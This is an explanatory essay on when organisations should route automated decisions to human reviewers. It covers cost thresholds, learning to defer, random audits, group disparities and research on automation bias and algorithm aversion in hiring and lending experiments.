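An organisation that can't have a person check every case needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. Most of these rules rely on the tool's own estimate of risk. The tool closes cases with a low estimate and sends the rest to reviewers. This works if the estimate is accurate and the reviewers are good at finding problems, but many organisations don't know whether either is true.

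### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a privacy tool has assessed a product change, and there is a chance *p* that the change has a serious problem. If the company launches it without a review, the expected loss is *pL*, where *L* is the loss from a missed problem. If a specialist looks first, the company pays *c* for the review, and the specialist catches a share *r* of real problems. The rest still get through, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The review is worth paying for when

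*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The company should therefore review any case where *p* is above *c* ÷ (*rL*). It has to choose *L* itself. A company that counts only the fine it expects for exposing a teenager's location will review fewer cases than one that also counts the harm to the teenager.

Suppose the tool sorts 10,000 product changes into three bands by risk, and 200 of the changes have serious privacy problems. A review costs €150, a missed problem costs €20,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the problems in the changes they review. Reviewing a change therefore saves money on average if its chance of having a serious problem is above 150 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000), or about 0.94%. Only the top two bands are above this threshold, so the company reviews those.

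| Band | Changes | Problems | Rate | Reviewed | Caught if *r* = 0.8 | Caught if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | No | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 800 | 72 | 9% | Yes | 58 | 29 |
| High | 200 | 110 | 55% | Yes | 88 | 44 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1,000 changes | 146 | 73 |

The company catches about 146 problems and misses 54. Only 18 of the misses are in the low band, and the other 36 are in changes that a specialist read and approved. Reviewing the low band as well would cost €1.35 million and catch about 14 more problems, at roughly €94,000 each.

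If *r* falls to 0.4, perhaps because reviewers have come to trust the tool, the company catches about 73 problems and misses 127. The threshold rises to about 1.9%, but the middle band is still far above it, so the routing stays the same. The company still reviews 1,000 changes and spends €150,000, so a manager who tracks only those two figures won't notice the decline. By this formula, reviewing the middle band is worth the money as long as reviewers catch at least one problem in twelve, so a review can pay for itself even if it misses most problems.

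This simple form of the rule does not account for reviewers' false alarms. If reviewers also block 5% of sound changes, and each blocked launch costs €10,000, the threshold rises from 0.94% to about 3.9%. The company would still review the top two bands, but it would wrongly block about 41 sound changes.

The averages can also hide cases that people should review. Suppose 300 changes in the low band affect apps for teenagers, and these account for 12 of the band's 18 problems. Their problem rate is 4%, well above the threshold, but the tool clears them because it has grouped them with 8,700 much safer changes.

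### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from research on pattern recognition, such as machine reading of printed characters. A machine that has to name every smudged letter will make many mistakes, so engineers let it refuse to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best rule for refusing and how the error rate depends on the refusal rate. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule as refusing whenever the chance of error is above a threshold, which depends on how serious an error is compared with a refusal.

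If an error costs *L* and a refusal costs *c*, the machine should refuse when its chance of error exceeds *c* ÷ *L*. The company's routing rule is the same when the reviewer is perfect (*r* = 1). In the example, the threshold would then be 0.75%.

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, no matter how well a person would handle the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called their approach learning to defer. They train the machine to reduce the whole system's errors, both the machine's on the cases it keeps and the person's on the cases it passes on. If the person's expected loss is the same for every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the older approach.

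Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detection model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor because the model's confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide anyway. Similarly, if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

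In its simplest form, the rule is to pass a case to a person when they are more likely than the tool to be right. If a tool has a 70% chance of correctly judging whether an obscure database deletes records on time, and a specialist has a 60% chance, the tool should keep the case. If the tool has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether a map endangers children, and the specialist has a 97% chance, the specialist should get the case, provided the improvement is worth the cost of the review. A rule based only on the tool's confidence would send the database case to the specialist and leave the map case with the tool.

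Learning to defer requires evidence of how well both the reviewers and the model decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and its routing rule together from samples of an expert's decisions. A company may have thousands of such decisions, but mostly on cases that its old routing rule sent to reviewers, so it doesn't know how well reviewers would do on the others. The company also needs to know which decisions were right.

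A reviewer's accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, they built a router that tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were correct and adjusts how many cases it sends that reviewer. It did better than standard methods on three tasks, but the reviewers were simulated. A company can use such a router only if someone checks the reviewers' decisions soon afterwards.

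The rule that routes cases to reviewers can affect how well they review them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data. When set to pass about 10% of all cases to reviewers, the methods passed on 38–48% of the rare ones. A hospital may want this, but it gives reviewers a different mix of cases from the one in the population.

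Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of their images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They did worse on whichever type they saw more often, probably because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row. The participants were not experts, so the size of the effect may differ for privacy lawyers, but a company that changes its routing can't assume that *r* will stay the same.

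### Why cleared cases need random checks

The example assumes that the low band has 18 problems, but a real company wouldn't know the number. Nobody looks for problems in a change the tool has cleared, so the company may hear of one only if a user notices the harm and complains. Its records could show zero problems in the low band whether the true number was 18 or 500.

To find out how often cleared changes in a band have problems, the company has to pick some at random and have specialists examine them. If specialists pick the ones that look suspicious, they may find more problems, but they can't work out the rate for the whole band.

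Suppose the company examines 320 randomly chosen changes and finds no problems. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of this is (1 − *q*)³²⁰, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.93%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the rate after *n* cases with no problems is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Here that is about 0.94%, the same as the threshold for review, so the company has reasonable evidence that reviewing the whole band wouldn't be worthwhile.

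The evidence is weaker than it may seem. A rate of 0.94% would mean about 84 problems in the low band instead of 18. The company would need about 1,500 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that specialists find every problem in the sample. If they find only 80%, the upper limit rises to about 1.2%, which is above the threshold. The company would then need 400 clean cases instead of 320. Specialists therefore have reason to examine the sample more thoroughly than in a routine review, for example by checking the questionnaire against the code.

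A random sample can easily miss problems in a small group of risky cases. Only about 11 of the 320 sampled changes would come from the 300 that affect teenagers, and there is a 65% chance that the sample would include none of the 12 problems in that group. The company can reduce this risk by taking a separate, larger sample from that group.

### When the risk score misleads

The routing formula requires the real chance of a problem, but the company has only the tool's estimate. If the tool estimates a 0.2% risk for changes whose real risk is 2%, those changes never reach a specialist. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates. Using a single threshold also assumes that the scores are equally reliable for all cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification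 Reliability* (2000) therefore proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

If the tool's scores are uniformly too low, the company can recalibrate them to match the rates it finds in samples. That doesn't help if the tool has put the cases in the wrong order. If the most dangerous change is at the bottom of the list, it will still be there after every score is multiplied by ten. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) counts such ranking errors separately from cases that are hard for any model and from errors in the model's estimates.

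A model can also be confident about a kind of case it wasn't trained on. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which could plausibly go either way, from novel ones, which differ greatly from the training data. Many common models learn only to tell one class from another, so they can't recognise novel cases. A tool trained on phone apps might clear a pair of smart glasses that films strangers, and do so with high confidence.

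A separate filter can compare each case with the training data before the model assesses it, so that unfamiliar cases go to a human reviewer. The filter may still miss some of these cases if the questionnaire omits what makes them unusual. For example, glasses with a built-in camera may look like an ordinary camera app if the questionnaire doesn't ask about bystanders.

Product teams may also learn which answers lead to a review. If "precise location" means waiting two weeks for a specialist and "approximate location" means launching today, a team with a deadline has a strong reason to choose the second answer whenever it seems defensible. Colleagues can spread this practice without lying, by passing on the wording that avoided a review last time.

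Suppose 200 changes move from the middle band to the low band in this way, and 20 of them have problems. Reviewers would have caught 16 of these. The rate in the low band rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%, still far below the threshold, so the company has no reason under the formula to change its routing. Random checks might reveal the problem eventually. A more direct method is to take the forms that teams edited just before submitting them and compare the answers with the code.

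### Unequal effects on different groups

In selective classification, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. This usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but some groups may benefit much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text. In one, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model skipped the half of the cases it was least confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model skipped more cases.

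This happens because the model makes many of its mistakes about the group it performs worst on with high confidence. One of the datasets had chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. If the model confidently classifies such a patient as healthy, a confidence threshold won't send the X-ray to a doctor.

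The same could happen in lending. A model that has learned to treat a short credit history as a sign of risk may reject recent immigrants who would have repaid, and do so with high confidence. More human review of uncertain cases would not help these applicants and might leave reviewers less time for their cases.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found a similar gap with a newer method, conformal prediction. The system gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, 90% in this paper. A company could close cases where the set has only one answer and send the others to a person.

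In a test with photos of birds, the sets included the right answer for 89% of all images, almost exactly the overall target, but for only 51% of images of waterbirds on land, which were rare in the training data. With a separate threshold for each group, the average for the worst group was 86–88% in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

Jones and colleagues had reduced the disparities by training models to be similarly accurate for every group. Octadion and colleagues found that, on their measure, the thresholds mattered far more than the training method. The choice of training method changed the worst group's result by up to 36 percentage points when the groups shared one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when they had separate thresholds.

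Separate thresholds require the organisation to know or guess which group each person belongs to, which raises privacy problems. They may also give less well-served groups larger sets of possible answers, so more of their cases would go to review. Octadion and colleagues cite a proof that a system can't in general give every group sets that are equally reliable and equal in size. An organisation may therefore have to choose between protecting groups equally from confident mistakes and reviewing their cases equally often.

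An automated tool can send cases to human review at similar rates across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly and set them to decline 20% of cases. The models declined 19–22% of cases in every gender category, but the rate varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) designed a method that adjusts an existing model to meet limits on both disparities and the share of cases it declines.

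Being sent to human review too often can also be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that shows its staff the model's prediction only when the model is fairly certain. People from groups with little credit data would more often go to a loan officer who decides without the prediction. They would wait longer, and their result would depend more on which officer they got. Two equally reliable borrowers could have quite different experiences because the model was trained on more data about people like one of them.

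Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. To justify the threshold, the lender would have to show that it was a proportionate way to reduce mistakes. That could be hard because there are alternatives, such as showing the officer every prediction with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues think this is easier to defend in law, but they don't claim to know whether it leads to better decisions. An officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse.

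An employer looking for discrimination may do better to review decisions that would change if the software treated the applicant as a member of the advantaged group, rather than choosing cases by the software's confidence. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on US census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for passing a hiring screen. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the strongest signal found 55% of the people the software had harmed, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%.

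The result partly reflects how Barach defined harm. A person counted as harmed if changing details such as sex, race and age group turned a rejection into an acceptance, and the ranking also relied on changing those details. Like other counterfactual tests, the method would miss discrimination through any unlisted detail, such as distance from the office.

### Other reasons to involve a person

Some reasons for review have little to do with the tool's confidence. The most obvious is severity, *L* in the formula. Suppose a few changes in the low band could reveal where victims of domestic violence live, and the company values that harm at €2 million. The review threshold for those changes drops below 0.01%, so a specialist should read them even if the tool estimates the risk at 0.2%.

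Severe cases are hard to recognise before anyone has read them. Protti doesn't explain how Meta identifies the high-impact cases it reserves for experts. A fixed trigger, such as any use of children's location data, is crude, but it works regardless of the tool's risk score, as long as the team reports the data correctly.

An organisation can also choose cases by whether it could undo a mistake. If a new menu confuses users, the company can restore the old one the next day. If a map reveals someone's address to a violent former partner, the partner will still know the address after the company removes the map. A benefits agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but the claimant may already have lost their home. When mistakes are reversible, it may be enough to let the software act and watch the results, but a person should approve irreversible steps beforehand.

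The formula doesn't work for contested value judgements, such as whether a product's benefits justify some risk of stalking, because nobody can calculate *p* or *r* without an agreed right answer. The company should send these cases to someone senior enough to stop the launch, rather than to whichever reviewer is free.

Finally, the person affected may ask for a review because they know something that isn't in the file. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes banks that use a traffic-light system. Green means the loan is approved, red means it is refused, and yellow means it goes to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff generally can't change a green or red result.

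One adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who he had assumed couldn't get a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. A system that uses current income may not flag its result as uncertain in such a case, because its data don't show that the parents will soon be earning more.

Review on request can catch mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, which a threshold would miss. But people who know they can ask may still lack the time or be unable to explain their situation. The parents had an adviser who raised their case with the right colleague. If cases reached a reviewer only on request, applicants without that kind of help would be left with the software's mistakes.

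### Whether some decisions always need a person

Many people believe that a human should make certain decisions even if software would make fewer mistakes. Someone facing prison can try to persuade a judge, who has to listen, give reasons and answer for the sentence, and a lower error rate doesn't replace any of this. Sargeant and colleagues similarly treat the unaided human decision as the baseline in criminal justice and hold that any use of an algorithm needs to be justified against it.

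Sargeant and colleagues discuss *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated score of how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The score could not be the only basis for the sentence, and it had to come with written warnings about its limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings help much, because judges are poorly equipped to evaluate the score and may still anchor on it. If they are right, having a human judge does not guarantee a defendant much independent judgement.

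Error rates are also less reliable in these settings than for scanned letters. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A claim that software makes fewer mistakes than loan officers therefore depends partly on guesses about the applicants both turned down.

The reply is that most applicants want the right answer quickly, and a human decision may be neither right nor quick. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. Caseworkers take six weeks and wrongly refuse 60 of them, while software decides the same day and wrongly refuses 30. If half of those refused appeal and win, 30 people go without the benefit under the caseworkers and 15 under the software. Hundreds of people also avoid a six-week wait with the software, and anyone who wants a hearing can still have one.

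This is a strong argument if claimants know about the appeal and get a proper review before the rent is due. Even then, the 15 people who lose out are unlikely to be random, because those who are ill, can't read the letter well or have given up on the agency are less likely to appeal. They may also need the money most.

An agency can avoid part of this conflict by letting software approve claims but not refuse them. Most people then get their money the same day, and anyone the software would have turned down gets a decision from a caseworker without having to appeal. But the software will approve some claims it shouldn't, and caseworkers will review only cases it would have refused. This arrangement is harder to apply to criminal sentencing, where even the lightest outcome is usually a punishment.

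## How people judge when a machine has already answered

A case that reaches a reviewer usually comes with the software's answer, such as a score, a ranking or a list of risks. How many problems the reviewer catches depends on how they use that answer. Some people accept it when they should have checked it, some reject it when it is better than their own judgement, and some accept it mainly when it fits what they already thought. Researchers have found all three behaviours, sometimes in the same group of people.

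### Two errors in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias covers two errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output although better evidence is available. For example, a tool might wrongly label the friend map's location data as approximate, and the specialist might repeat the label without looking at the code. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the software didn't point it out. For example, the tool's list of risks might leave out teenagers, and the specialist might not think of them either.

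In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events, each requiring a button press.

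Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. Students with the aid missed 2.44, although the information was on the screen. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

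The aid still improved the overall score. On the 88 events where it worked, students with the aid responded correctly to about 83 and students without it to about 72. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on those events, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 article describes the people without the aid as outperforming the others, which fits these figures only for the events where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88, the students would have done better without the aid.

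These results suggest that a tool and a reviewer can miss more problems together than their separate error rates predict. Suppose a tool misses 100 of 1,000 privacy problems, and a specialist working alone would catch 90% of those 100. If the specialist reviews without seeing the tool's list, 10 problems get through. If the specialist reads the list first and then catches only 60% of what it left out, 40 get through. A company won't discover this by testing the tool and the specialist separately, because the specialist's performance drops only when they work with the tool.

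### Why people accept a wrong answer

One proposed cause is that people want to save effort, because checking takes time and feels like a waste when it nearly always confirms the software's answer. But in Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid found the task as difficult as the others did and reported trying as hard. They were no better at following the target, so they don't seem to have moved their attention from the gauges to steering. They may have watched the gauges less without realising it.

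Reviewers also learn to trust a tool that has been accurate in the past. A reviewer who has seen a tool give 200 right answers in a row can reasonably expect the next one to be right. But those 200 cases may be a poor guide to an unusual case, such as a product with a new kind of sensor. The students didn't trust the aid blindly. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Even so, those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors.

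A more accurate tool may make its reviewers perform worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but, when given higher-quality AI, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

People may also anchor on the software's answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. A loan officer who would estimate a 10% risk of default from an applicant's payslips alone might settle on 25% after first seeing the software's score of 30%. This can happen even if the officer reads every page. Skitka draws a related distinction between people who never look at the other evidence and people who see it but give it less weight than the automated advice. Requiring officers to open the payslips would help only those who hadn't been looking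 at them.

The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility, where people feel less responsible because someone or something else is also keeping watch. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, which may have distracted them, but many real colleagues have other work too. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches goes further than this experiment by requiring two people to verify the match separately.

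Professional pilots make these errors as well. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel more accountable during simulated flights, but this did not significantly affect their performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That may be because a sense of responsibility makes people careful, or because careful people tend to feel responsible.

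Pilots also "remembered" seeing evidence that they would have expected but that wasn't there. A loan officer might similarly give an honest account of a check that never took place. Companies in Uber's position have to show a court what their reviewers looked at, and a log of the files each reviewer opened would be better evidence than the reviewers' memories.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting welcome advice

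Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation even when following it would give better results. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The algorithm's mistakes put them off, although the human made larger ones.

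Recruiters may also care where advice comes from. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Alain Lacroux and Christelle Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI.

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it fits one's own view. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it by asking people to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count as a lack of automation bias. The participants could still have relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert by Skitka's standard, which compares people who have an aid with people who have none.

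In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. So reviewers may use a prediction to support a prejudice, even when it comes from a human adviser.

The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants were ordinary citizens, so training or professional habits could also explain the difference.

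Earlier experiments found a similar problem with risk scores in criminal justice. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss a court date before trial. People who saw a computer's risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the score and their own predictions were. Using the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. This bias came from how people used the score, so a court that tested only the score would not have found it.

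### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers work mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which showed how productive they would be if hired. Each also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed.

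They then trained AI systems to predict that performance. The generic system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 used the fair system, and 477 used the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair system that relying on it would not. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

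Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted they would be.

The professionals did worse by ignoring the advice. According to the team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), bankers without AI got back about 109 units for every 100 they lent, roughly what they would have got by choosing applicants at random. Bankers with the generic system got about 110, but would have got about 120 if they had always followed its recommendations. Those with the fair system got about 107 and would have got about 115. Recruiters also did worse than if they had followed the recommendations. The estimated gains from following the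 systems may be too high, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants on which to test them.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals remained biased against Italian applicants. With the generic system, the professionals favoured men and were also less likely to choose Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues state the gender result more cautiously in parts of the longer report, where the reversal is clearest among male professionals.

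The professionals had little insight into how the AI affected them. Despite the warning, those who used the generic system rated it no less fair than the others rated the fair system. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A company that asks its reviewers whether they trust a tool or think it is fair may learn almost nothing about how the tool affects them.

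### How people can resist advice and still absorb its bias

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in their conference paper that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), describes overseers as "just as likely to follow advice" from a system whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair. This is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the 55% could easily conclude that the professionals usually followed the AI's recommendations.

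The low rate of agreement is compatible with the shift towards discrimination. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman. Without advice, they choose the woman 520 times. A biased system then recommends the man in 800 pairs and the woman in 200, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time. They choose the man in 440 of the first 800 pairs and in 90 of the other 200, for a total of 530 men and 470 women. They reject 450 recommendations, yet the advice turns a small advantage for women into a disadvantage.

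The reviewers' overrides did not protect women because the reviewers rejected good and bad recommendations at the same rate. To offset the bias, they would have had to reject recommendations of men more often than recommendations of women. A regulator that sees a 45% override rate might reasonably conclude that these reviewers have real authority and use it, but it would still need to check which recommendations they reject.

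EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, treats meaningful oversight and effective oversight as separate requirements. It calls oversight meaningful if people are actively involved in a way that improves decisions, and effective if their involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The professionals in the experiment were free to choose any applicant, but the generic system still made their choices more discriminatory.

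Whether "algorithm aversion" is the right name depends partly on what counts as a better result. The professionals would have earned more by following the generic system, so in that sense they were wrong to reject it. But they would also have discriminated more if they had followed it more often. An employer that rewards recruiters only for how well their hires perform could push them to follow such a system and discriminate more.

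The conference paper also concludes that people overrode the fair system partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. The preferences that the professionals stated before the test did affect their choices, but about as strongly without AI as with either system. The fair system therefore failed to remove people's biases, but the results don't show that it made those biases worse. This is reassuring, because an earlier theory held that people might use unbiased advice as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely.

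The evidence for selective adherence is also mixed. The generic system pushed male professionals towards male applicants more than it did female professionals. But its effect against Italian applicants was stronger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when working without AI.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who were generally positive about using AI at work. The volunteers distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. When these conflicted with their idea of fairness, they tended to put their employer's interests first and expressed no willingness to challenge their employer's guidelines.

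This suggests that human review can also fail because the reviewer applies the company's standard instead of the law's. The cockpit experiments couldn't reveal this because a pilot and an airline both want the plane to land safely. A recruiter, however, may notice that a system favours men and accept it because the company has always hired that way. Better training in spotting software errors wouldn't change that decision, since the recruiter has already checked the output properly.

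The interviewees also believed they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They were more willing to let AI analyse data than to let it guide a decision. This may help explain why the professionals rejected so much advice, though their own choices in the experiment were no better than chance.

The thirteen volunteers complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, so they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They can't represent all 1,411 participants, but a loan officer who never hears what happened to rejected applicants has the same difficulty telling whether a decision was right.

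### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement between people and biased advice. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. The decisions covered 16 occupations, eight with high pay and status (such as nurse practitioner) and eight with low pay and status (such as housekeeper).

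For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, depending on the version of the test. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him. Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

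Participants made their first decision without advice and the next three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the preferences of real language models in a résumé-screening test. With severe bias, every recommended candidate came from the same racial group. The researchers told participants only that they wanted to compare AI recommendations with people's choices and see whether the advice saved time.

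The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of decisions favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

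When the system was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they resisted slightly but still followed it about 90% of the time, or about 85% for low-status jobs. The direction of the bias made little difference, so these participants were not simply using the advice to justify a preference for white candidates.

The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. These participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the system strongly favoured non-white candidates. This is consistent with anchoring, although the experiment couldn't separate anchoring from other causes.

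Among people who considered the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched a familiar stereotype, such as white men in high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4% on average, compared with 49.3% when the bias went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar bias was more obvious. If so, reviewers may catch the discrimination they have learned to expect but miss new patterns. This would matter if newer models favour different groups from older ones, as the résumé tests by Castleman and colleagues suggest.

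Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status, as a sign of associations they may not be aware of. According to a University of Washington summary, bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first.

The evidence for that drop is weaker than it sounds. People who took the test first tended to choose about 13% more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The order of the tasks affected choices differently for high- and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. The results also don't show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. It may have made them rely less on stereotypes in general, which would be useful but wouldn't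 solve the problem of biased advice.

### Why the two experiments differ

Both experiments showed that biased advice can make people's choices more biased, even when they are free to reject it. People followed the advice much more closely in one experiment than in the other.

| | Joint Research Centre | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Members of the public in the United States |
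| Candidates | Pairs with different characteristics | Four equally qualified men and one unqualified man |
| Form of the advice | Grades for each characteristic and overall | Recommendations of particular candidates |
| Pay | Depended on the chosen applicants' performance | Fixed |
| Warning about bias | Yes | No |
| Main measure of agreement | How often people chose the applicant with the higher grade | Which racial group received most of the places |

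Neither experiment changed these features one at a time, so any explanation of the gap is conjecture. The most convincing one is that the choices themselves were different. In Washington, the four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could use the advice as a tiebreaker, and following it seemed to have no downside. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and other ways, and the professionals had views about what mattered, so they had more reasons to disagree with the advice. If this explanation is right, reviewers are most vulnerable to biased advice in close cases, where a small influence is enough to change the result.

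Pay doesn't explain much by itself. The European professionals would have earned more by following the AI, so their pay should have made them more likely to agree with it. But pay could have had the opposite effect if they cared more about the result and wrongly trusted their own judgement.

A warning about bias can't explain why the European professionals rejected the fair system's advice, because they weren't told that it would discriminate. They ignored it about as often as the generic system. Wilson and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied less on AI recommendations once they noticed that the recommendations were biased, but being told in the instructions about a bias may have less effect than noticing it in a particular case.

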